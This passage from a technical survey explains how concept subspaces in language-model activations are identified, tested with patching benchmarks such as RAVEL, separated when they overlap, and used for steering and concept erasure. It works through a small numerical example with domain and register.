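
For the swaps, Tang and colleagues used entities that have answers under two relations and patched the subspace component of the activations from a prompt for one relation into a prompt for the other. Llama then gave the answer for the source prompt's relation in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.5% without patching, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same dimension and 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task. In the translation task, swaps succeeded in 65 to 67% of cases with the concept subspace and never with its complement.

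An intervention that does nothing fails this test, so passing it is much stronger evidence than preserved output. Tang and colleagues also crossed five relations with three prompt formats and measured clustering with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score for relation rose from 0.11 in the full activation to 0.41 in the concept subspace, while the score for format fell from 0.13 to −0.01, so little clustering by format remained.

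However, the complement also carries some task information. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues took the change in activation caused by the examples and added either its concept part or its complement to the activations for a prompt without examples. With 12 examples, the concept part gave about 66% accuracy and the complement 58%, compared with 75% for the full prompt. They therefore describe the subspace as the dominant carrier of task information.

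It is also unclear whether the subspace represents the relation or the answer. The labels in the covariance were the model's output vectors for the first token of each correct answer, and layer 30 is close to the output. The source and base prompts in each swap had the same entity, so patching from a prompt about France's capital into one about France's language could succeed by copying "Paris". This could be tested by using a prompt about Japan's capital as the source. The patched prompt about France should then give "Paris" if the subspace carries the relation and "Tokyo" if it carries the answer.

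Muratore and Mathis (2026) made this distinction in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. They trained 16-dimensional subspaces in Gemma-2-2B to represent the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Suppose the base labels its options X, C, P and A, the source labels them K, B, Q and D, and the fourth option is correct in the source. After the subspace is patched from the source into the base, the model should answer A if the subspace carries the position, but D if it carries the source's answer. On 44 pairs where the two predictions differed, patching their subspace produced the base's label at the source's correct position 67% of the time and the source's own label 9% of the time. A subspace from distributed alignment search did slightly better, with 77% and 5%.

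### Causing a change and isolating it

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, had earlier built a benchmark that scores both halves of the test. It covers attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test a subspace for continent, they patch from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. The benchmark has three scores:

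- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the source's value.
- Iso is the share of prompts about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes.
- Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso.

Leaving the model unchanged would score about 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, and so about 50% on Disentangle. In the first tests, on Llama-2-7B, three methods did no better than this on Disentangle for new entities: replacing the whole activation scored 40.5%, PCA 39.5% and a sparse autoencoder 48.6%. Distributed alignment search scored 56.5%, and a version trained to improve both Cause and Iso scored 60.1%, or 65.6% on new prompt templates. Adding dimensions to a subspace generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

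None of the five supervised methods could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. The data may be partly responsible for the failure on country and language, since no one can build a balanced design from real cities. That explanation is less convincing for latitude and longitude, which Huang and colleagues describe as the least correlated of the pairs they discuss. They say the model may not represent some attributes separately.

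Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, included three of the city attributes in a larger benchmark. Across its tasks, distributed alignment search did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than individual neurons. The highest scores since then appear in Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Muratore and Mathis later added their own method and a random baseline. These are the percentages of correct outcomes for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

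| Patched part | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Random subspace | 62 (62) | 51 (51) | 56 (57) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Subspace by Muratore and Mathis | 64 (77) | 54 (63) | 60 (67) |
| Distributed alignment search | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
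| Orthogonal projection with a nonlinear step | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |

In half of the test pairs, patching should leave the tested attribute unchanged, so even a random subspace scores 51 to 62%. The random score is probably highest for continent because two cities are often on the same continent, in which case patching doesn't change the correct answer. Distributed alignment search scores only 7 to 13 points above the random baseline on average.

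The method in the last row has a much larger advantage, but it no longer uses a purely linear subspace. Arad and colleagues warn that flexible nonlinear methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain, and call for further controls.

### Activations outside their normal range

As Huang and colleagues point out, most possible interventions set an activation to a value that no input produces. The response may then not show how the model works on real text. Patching in a whole activation from another text avoids this problem at the place of the intervention, but patching only a subspace can still produce a value that never occurs, because it combines parts of two activations.

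In the running example, suppose we patch the domain subspace, the line along (1, 0, 0), from formal medical prose, (3, 1, −1), into casual legal prose, (−3, −1, −1). The result is (3, −1, −1), which is not the activation of any cell. Its dot product with the reading vector for domain, (1, −1, 0)/2, is 2, twice the value of 1 that every real medical text in the dataset gives.

An unusual combination can also produce a convincing but misleading result. Suppose the first of two coordinates is −1 for legal texts and +1 for medical ones, but does not affect later layers. The second coordinate is 0 for every text, but raising it would make later layers produce medical words. Patching along the direction (1, 1) from a medical text into a legal one changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output becomes medical, although neither coordinate transmits domain to the output when the model processes real text.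 Muratore and Mathis acknowledge the general problem that a subspace can change the output by a route unrelated to the concept.

Distributed alignment search and other methods that train a subspace to change the output can find such a direction. In this example, a regression on the labels would return (1, 0), because the second coordinate doesn't vary with domain, and patching along (1, 0) would correctly have no effect.

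Limiting the size of an intervention helps only partly. When Muratore and Mathis steer the model with a computed edit instead of a source text, they cap the edit's length at the 95th percentile of the distances between randomly paired prompts. In the two-coordinate example, the patch is 1.41 long, shorter than the distance of 2 between a legal and a medical text, so it would probably fall within such a limit. Researchers should also check whether the patched activation lies near real ones, especially along directions with little natural variation.

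The same concern applies to a noise experiment by Tang and colleagues. Adding noise about twice as long as the activation reduced accuracy to just over 20% in the concept subspace, but left it at roughly two-thirds in the complement. Activations with that much noise are far from any real one. The noise was also spread over 73 directions in the concept subspace and 4,023 in the complement, so it was about seven times larger per direction in the concept subspace. Noise of the same length in a random 73-dimensional subspace would have been a better comparison.

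## Why subspaces overlap and how to separate them

Two concept subspaces can overlap because of the dataset, because of noise in the estimates or because the model uses some of the same directions for both concepts. The remedies differ, so the researcher should find the cause before trying to separate the subspaces:

| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Correlated labels or an unmatched nuisance | Refit on balanced texts, or with a column for the nuisance, and see whether the angle changes |
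| Noise in the estimates | Compute the corrected cosine from two halves of the items |
| An interaction between the factors | Estimate the effect of one factor separately at each level of the other |
| Directions that change between regions of activation space | Group the activations into clusters and estimate the effect in each cluster |
| Sharing in the model | Rule out the other causes, then intervene on the shared part |

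In the dataset where 75% of formal texts and 25% of casual ones are medical, the difference-of-means directions for domain and register have a cosine of 0.96. Joint regression lowers it to 0.71, so the correlated labels caused part of the overlap and the rest comes from the activations. A nuisance variable such as length can cause overlap in the same way if it isn't matched across groups.

Independent noise in the two estimates lowers the measured cosine, so the corrected cosine is usually larger. If it is smaller, the estimates probably share noise, for instance because both subtract the same reference texts.

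When two concepts interact, a single angle between their directions can be misleading. Adding the interaction term dr(0, 0.5, 0) leaves the main effects of domain and register 45 degrees apart, but the register effect is now 56 degrees from the domain direction in medicine and 27 degrees from it in law.

### Sharing in the model

Some overlap between subspaces is unavoidable if a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with five directions in a plane, which can't all be at right angles to each other. It also distinguishes overlap from rotation. Suppose two neurons each respond to a different concept. If we rotate both concept directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both concepts, but the directions are still at right angles. Neurons that respond to several concepts are therefore not evidence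 that the concepts' subspaces overlap.

Overlapping directions don't always cause information loss either. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) uses "linear superposition" to mean that a linear decoder can still recover the value of an overlapping feature almost exactly. Domain and register in the running example meet this condition despite the 45-degree angle between them.

To test whether the shared part matters for the output, we can remove it from a steering vector and measure how much of the vector's effect remains. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) did this with several families of directions that change how a model describes its own attitude to risk. The directions for risk dispositions and for Big Five personality profiles overlapped, but they kept an average of 72% and 76% of their effects, respectively, when one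 other family was removed at a time.

The paper points out that an effect can survive the removal of any one of the other families and still depend on them together. For example, removing either (1, 0, 0) or (0, 1, 0) from (1, 1, 0) leaves 71% of its length, but removing both leaves nothing. A complete test therefore also removes the combined span of the other concepts and compares the result with removing a random subspace of the same dimension.

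An overlap can affect behaviour less than the geometry suggests. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60. Steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, but the change in carelessness was only 18% as large as the change in nervousness.

### Separate codes for independent processes

Shai and colleagues offer a theory of when a model should develop separate subspaces. To predict the next token, a model has to track the probable state of the process that generates the text. If several processes generate the text, the model could use a joint code that covers every combination of their states, or a separate code for each process.

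The experiments use five processes, and three numbers describe the state of each, so the joint code has 3⁵ = 243 numbers. The code is normalised, like probabilities that must sum to 1, so one number is redundant and the code needs 242 dimensions. A separate code for one process needs 3 − 1 = 2 dimensions, so five separate codes need 10.

Encoding each process separately can reduce accuracy. Suppose there are two processes, each in state A or B, and the text so far leaves only AA and BB possible, with equal probability. The separate codes give each process a 50% probability of being in state A. They would be the same if all four combinations were equally likely, so they lose the information that the two states must match. Separate codes lose nothing only if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the tokens so far, the state of one process provides no further information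 about the state of another.

At each step, every process emits one of three or four symbols, and each of the 432 combinations of symbols has its own token. A token's number gives no indication that it stands for a combination. Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on sequences of eight such tokens. The main models had 120-dimensional activations, too small for the full joint code, but larger models with 480 dimensions also learned separate codes. The separation was already in the input embeddings, which had about 12 important dimensions. Separate codes for the symbols would need 12, because three processes have three symbols (2 dimensions each) and two have four (3 dimensions each).

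To find the subspace of one process, they varied that process while holding the symbols of the other four fixed. They subtracted the mean activation for each fixed setting, pooled the results over many settings and applied PCA. This procedure captures interactions as well as main effects. In the running example with the interaction, it would find two dimensions for register instead of one, because the register effect differs between law and medicine.

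After training, the five subspaces had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined. Equal counts would show only that the subspaces have no direction in common, although the paper treats them as a sign of orthogonality. For example, domain and register have one dimension each and two together, but they are 45 degrees apart. The average squared cosine is better evidence of orthogonality. It fell for all ten pairs of processes during training, though only in the first two principal components of each process, the number the theory predicts. Two of the processes spread over about four dimensions each, which explains why the total was 14 rather than the predicted 10.

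Shai and colleagues then introduced two kinds of dependence:

- **A chain.** The behaviour of each process depended on symbols from earlier processes in the chain. The states were correlated but still conditionally independent given the tokens, and the activations again settled at about 10 dimensions.
- **Noise.** With a fixed probability, a random token replaced the correct one. A model can't tell which tokens are random, and this uncertainty links its estimates of the five states, so separate codes lose information. The activations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps, and then expanded. With up to 5% noise the expansion was slight, but from 10% upwards the models used more and more dimensions.

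The chain shows that correlated concepts can have separate codes. Shai and colleagues interpret the early stage of the noise experiment as a built-in preference for separate codes. Another possible explanation is that training fits the largest components of the signal first, and the separate codes contain most of the signal in these data.

### From synthetic processes to natural language

Shai and colleagues consider it plausible that larger models also learn separate codes. But natural language should produce more overlap than their synthetic data because it involves many more concepts, which have to fit into a limited number of dimensions. A single word may also leave both domain and register uncertain, whereas each token in their noise-free data identifies the symbol of every process.

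Conditional independence is also unlikely to hold exactly. Suppose the opening of a text could come from either a casual medical message or a formal legal one. Learning the domain would then tell us the register, and separate codes would lose this connection. The theory also applies to the parts of the process that generates the text, which may not match a researcher's labels. The experiments are therefore a reason to look for separate subspaces in language models, but not to expect the domain and register subspaces to be at right angles.

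The amount of overlap between the same two concepts can also differ between models. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) erased gender from representations of biographies while trying to preserve profession. Erasing gender completely reduced accuracy for profession only mildly with DeepSeek's representations, clearly less than with BERT's. The paper concludes that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link between gender and profession in the world.

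### Directions that change between regions

A regression on the labels gives each concept one subspace for the whole activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, argue that this is too restrictive. They divide the space into regions, each with its own centre and its own subspace:

activation = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ span the region's subspace, and z holds the activation's coordinates in it. If law and medicine each formed a region in the running example, the centres would be (−2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0). The difference between the centres would represent domain, while register and shape would vary within each region. One global register direction would be enough if (1, 1, 0) described formality in both regions. If the formality direction differed between regions, the global estimate would average the two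 directions and match neither.

An interaction is the special case in which the regions follow one of the researcher's factors. Clusters can also reveal changes that no label describes, such as a register effect that differs between instructions and complaints. The comparison works only if each cluster contains both formal and casual texts, and it needs the split-half correction because noise alone will make estimates from small clusters differ.

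Shafran and colleagues fitted the model without labels to 100 million activations at each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The fitted models had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with 10 dimensions. Some regions covered a broad topic, such as film genres, and others covered a single word in different contexts. For 670 regions from the 8,000-region models, they used a language model to judge whether each of the three nearest regions shared the original region's theme. At least one did for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36% and all three for 20%. A concept such as emotion may therefore extend over several neighbouring regions.

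They also compared the regions with sparse autoencoders. Weighted by length, 96% of the parts in their decomposition were interpretable, compared with 29% for the autoencoders. The two figures aren't fully comparable. Their method splits an activation into a centre and an offset, and annotators judged the offset by its nearest neighbours. The autoencoders use many vectors per activation, and a language model judged these by comparing their existing descriptions with the text.

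The interventions allow a more direct comparison with a global subspace. Shafran and colleagues trained a mask that selects region centres and directions for each variable, then patched the selected parts. The variables are the three city attributes from RAVEL and the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes:

| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Distributed alignment search |
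|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

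The regions did better than the autoencoders throughout. But distributed alignment search, which trains one global subspace per variable, did better than the regions in six of the eight rows, and far better for position. These results therefore don't show that a global subspace is inadequate for the variables tested.

The two parts of the regional model carry different information. In Gemma, using only the centres left the results for the city attributes almost unchanged (86, 64 and 59%) but lowered the result for position from 80% to 39%. In steering tests, moving activations towards a centre had a median score roughly twice that of the autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although it did less well at one of Llama's layers. A supervised steering method and plain prompting both scored higher.

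For a factorial dataset, the global regression is still the natural starting point because it is easier to estimate and test. Local subspaces are worth using when effects differ between clusters by more than noise can explain and local effects improve predictions for new items.

### Orthogonalising in sequence

A common way to separate overlapping directions is to keep one and subtract its component from the other. In the running example without the interaction, we can start with the domain direction, (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the component of the register effect along it gives

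(1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0)

If we start with register instead, (1, 1, 0) stays as it is, and the domain direction becomes

(2, 0, 0) − (1, 1, 0) = (1, −1, 0)

Either way, the two directions are at right angles. The table shows how much of the variance in the texts' scores along each direction comes from the wrong concept:

| Method | Register's share of domain scores | Domain's share of register scores |
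|---|---|---|
| Original encoding directions | 20% | 50% |
| Orthogonalised, domain first | 20% | 0% |
| Orthogonalised, register first | 0% | 50% |
| Both directions turned apart equally | 8% | 26% |
| Reading vectors | 0% | 0% |

The second concept can now be read without any of the first mixed in, but the reading of the first is as mixed as before. With more concepts, the reading along each direction excludes the concepts earlier in the order but can still include later ones. For two concepts, turning both directions by the same angle avoids choosing an order, but leaves both readings slightly mixed. Only the reading vectors separate both concepts completely, and they are not at right angles to each other.

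Orthogonalised directions are poor steering vectors for the same reason they are poor reading vectors. Adding (1, −1, 0) to an activation also makes the text more casual. This could explain a result in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026), which forced the directions for personality traits to be orthogonal. Steering one trait still affected others, and the steering sometimes became weaker. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also found that strict orthogonality made steering substantially less effective, and attributed the loss to shared components that the model needs for coherent text.

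*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov et al., 2026) uses a gentler version of the sequence. It trains a probe for one trait and uses the probe's weights as a steering vector. It then trains the probe for the next trait on a mix of ordinary activations and ones steered by random amounts along the earlier vectors. These shifts act as noise, so the new probe learns to ignore them. If we trained a domain probe on the running example with large random shifts along (1, 1, 0), its weights would approach a multiple of (1, −1, 0), the reading vector for domain.

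In Llama-3-8B, the method produced high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism together. Hoppe and colleagues left independently trained vectors out of that comparison because using them together made the text incoherent. The order of the traits still matters because the probe for the first trait is trained without the later shifts.

### Orthogonal and oblique removal

Removing a concept raises the same problem. Every method considered here that removes register from the running example has the form

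h − (w·h)b

with b = (1, 1, 0), the register effect. The vector w determines how much of b to subtract, and w·b must equal 1 to remove register completely. The methods differ only in w, which determines what happens to domain:

| Removal | w | Domain effect afterwards | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | (1, 1, 0)/2 | (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 |
| LEACE, with noise of variance 1 | (1, 5, 0)/6 | (1.67, −0.33, 0) | 1.70 |
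| Oblique, with the reading vector | (0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | 2 |

Orthogonal removal also subtracts (1, 1, 0) from the domain effect, because that effect has a component along the register direction. Oblique removal measures register with a vector orthogonal to the domain effect, so it leaves that effect whole. It maps both formal medical prose, (3, 1, −1), and casual medical prose, (1, −1, −1), to (2, 0, −1). Shape is unchanged in all three cases.

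*To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), which removes concepts from image generators, protects the retained concept differently. It subtracts from the directions to erase the part that lies in the retained concept's span, then erases only the rest. In the running example, protecting domain this way would mean deleting only the second coordinate. The domain effect would stay whole, but the (1, 0, 0) part of the register effect would also remain, and a linear probe could still identify the register of 75% of texts.

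*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, a method that imposes both conditions. The projection must remove all covariance between the activations and one label and leave their covariance with another label unchanged. Among the projections that do this, SPLICE chooses the one that changes the activations least. In the balanced running example, it gives the oblique removal in the table.

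One test on biographies removed gender and tried to keep whether the person was a professor. In the most extreme sample, 90% of the men and 10% of the women were professors. Orthogonal removal kept 0.1% of the squared length of the covariance with the professor label, LEACE kept 7% and SPLICE kept all of it.

These differences matter less if we train a new classifier afterwards. Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if the new classifier is linear, has no penalty and has a unique best fit. This is because the projections keep the same information, and training can adjust the classifier's weights to the form that information takes. The choice of w matters when the classifier has a penalty or when the rest of the model stays fixed, as in an intervention.

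Their language-model experiment is such a case. The prompts mention professions, and the model continues with "he" or "she". Holstege and colleagues tried to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". The table shows how much a one-point increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he", so 1 means no effect:

| Model | Projection | Stereotype | Factual gender |
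|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | Orthogonal | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | Orthogonal | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

All three projections nearly eliminate the effect of stereotypes. SPLICE retains the most factual gender, but the effect of factual gender still rises by about half in Llama 2 7B and falls by 29% in Llama 3 8B.

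Correlated labels could explain both the increase and why the stereotype effects end up below 1. In the confounded version of the running example, the covariances are the naive directions, (2.5, 0.5, 0) for domain and (2, 1, 0) for register. Keeping the naive domain direction and removing the naive register direction lengthens the true domain effect from 2 to 3.4. It also turns the true register effect into (−1.67, −0.33, 0), so formal texts move toward law. We can avoid both errors by building the projection from the effects in a joint regression instead of the covariances.

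### The costs of oblique removal

Oblique removal amplifies noise when the concepts have similar directions. Let θ be the angle between the encoding directions of domain and register. If the noise is equal in all directions, the variance of the measured register value w·h is

1 / sin²θ

times as large as it would be if the directions were at right angles. The factor is 2 at 45 degrees, 33 at 10 degrees and 132 at 5 degrees. The projection multiplies this noise by b and subtracts it from the activation, so the result can lie far from any natural activation. At small angles, even a slight error in an estimated direction changes w considerably. In a real model, some noise directions are weaker than others, and choosing w to avoid the strong ones reduces the problem.

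The reading vector also ignores only the concepts in the regression. Suppose urgency shifts activations by (0, 1, 0), but the researcher didn't include it. Because w = (0, 1, 0) can't distinguish urgency from formality, the oblique removal turns the urgency effect into

(0, 1, 0) − (1, 1, 0) = (−1, 0, 0)

Urgent texts now move towards law along the domain axis. Orthogonal removal would change the urgency effect less, to (−0.5, 0.5, 0). Adding urgency to the regression wouldn't help in this example, because three dimensions can't fit separate reading vectors for four concepts. 4,096 dimensions usually can, but the researcher has to know which concepts to protect.

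Avitan and colleagues try to avoid that requirement. They estimate where natural activations lie and project every edit onto that region, assuming this also protects concepts without labels. Their results across 119 settings support this assumption for erasure. But any concept that matters to the application still needs its own test, because an activation can lie in the natural region and still represent the wrong domain.

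### When to report a shared subspace

Sometimes two concepts are best described as sharing a subspace. If their encoding directions coincide, no linear method can separate them. If the angle between the directions is small, separation is possible but may be useless in practice. We can test a separation by repeating the whole analysis on bootstrap samples of the items. If the reading vectors change greatly from sample to sample, the data don't support splitting the concepts into separate subspaces.

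A shared subspace is also the better description of two concepts if the parts of their steering vectors that differ have little effect on the output. To test this, we remove the common part from each vector and steer with the remainder. If neither remainder changes the expression of its concept more than a random vector of the same length does, treating the two concepts as separately controllable would be misleading.

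A report can describe a shared subspace and still give the individual directions. In the running example, the plane of the first two coordinates contains everything about domain and register. A report can give this plane, the two encoding directions in it, the 45-degree angle between them and the reading vectors. If we add finance as a third domain and neutral as a third register, the fourth coordinate depends only on domain and the fifth only on register, so only the plane needs to be described jointly for both concepts.

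*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports an apparent case of sharing. It uses a separately trained steering vector for each of five traits of an AI agent: autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. All five vectors mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration shifted the autonomy measure by 1.29 standard deviations, but their own measures by only 0.52 and 0.40. The paper therefore describes one shared disposition, which it calls agency.

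The vectors still had different secondary effects. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the model's tool calls executed code, while 88% were web searches with the tool-use vector. The behavioural measures may also overlap, since a model that asks the user fewer questions will tend to score as both more autonomous and less deferential. Before settling on a single agency subspace, a researcher should cross the traits in a balanced set of tasks and score each trait with a measure that doesn't depend on the others.
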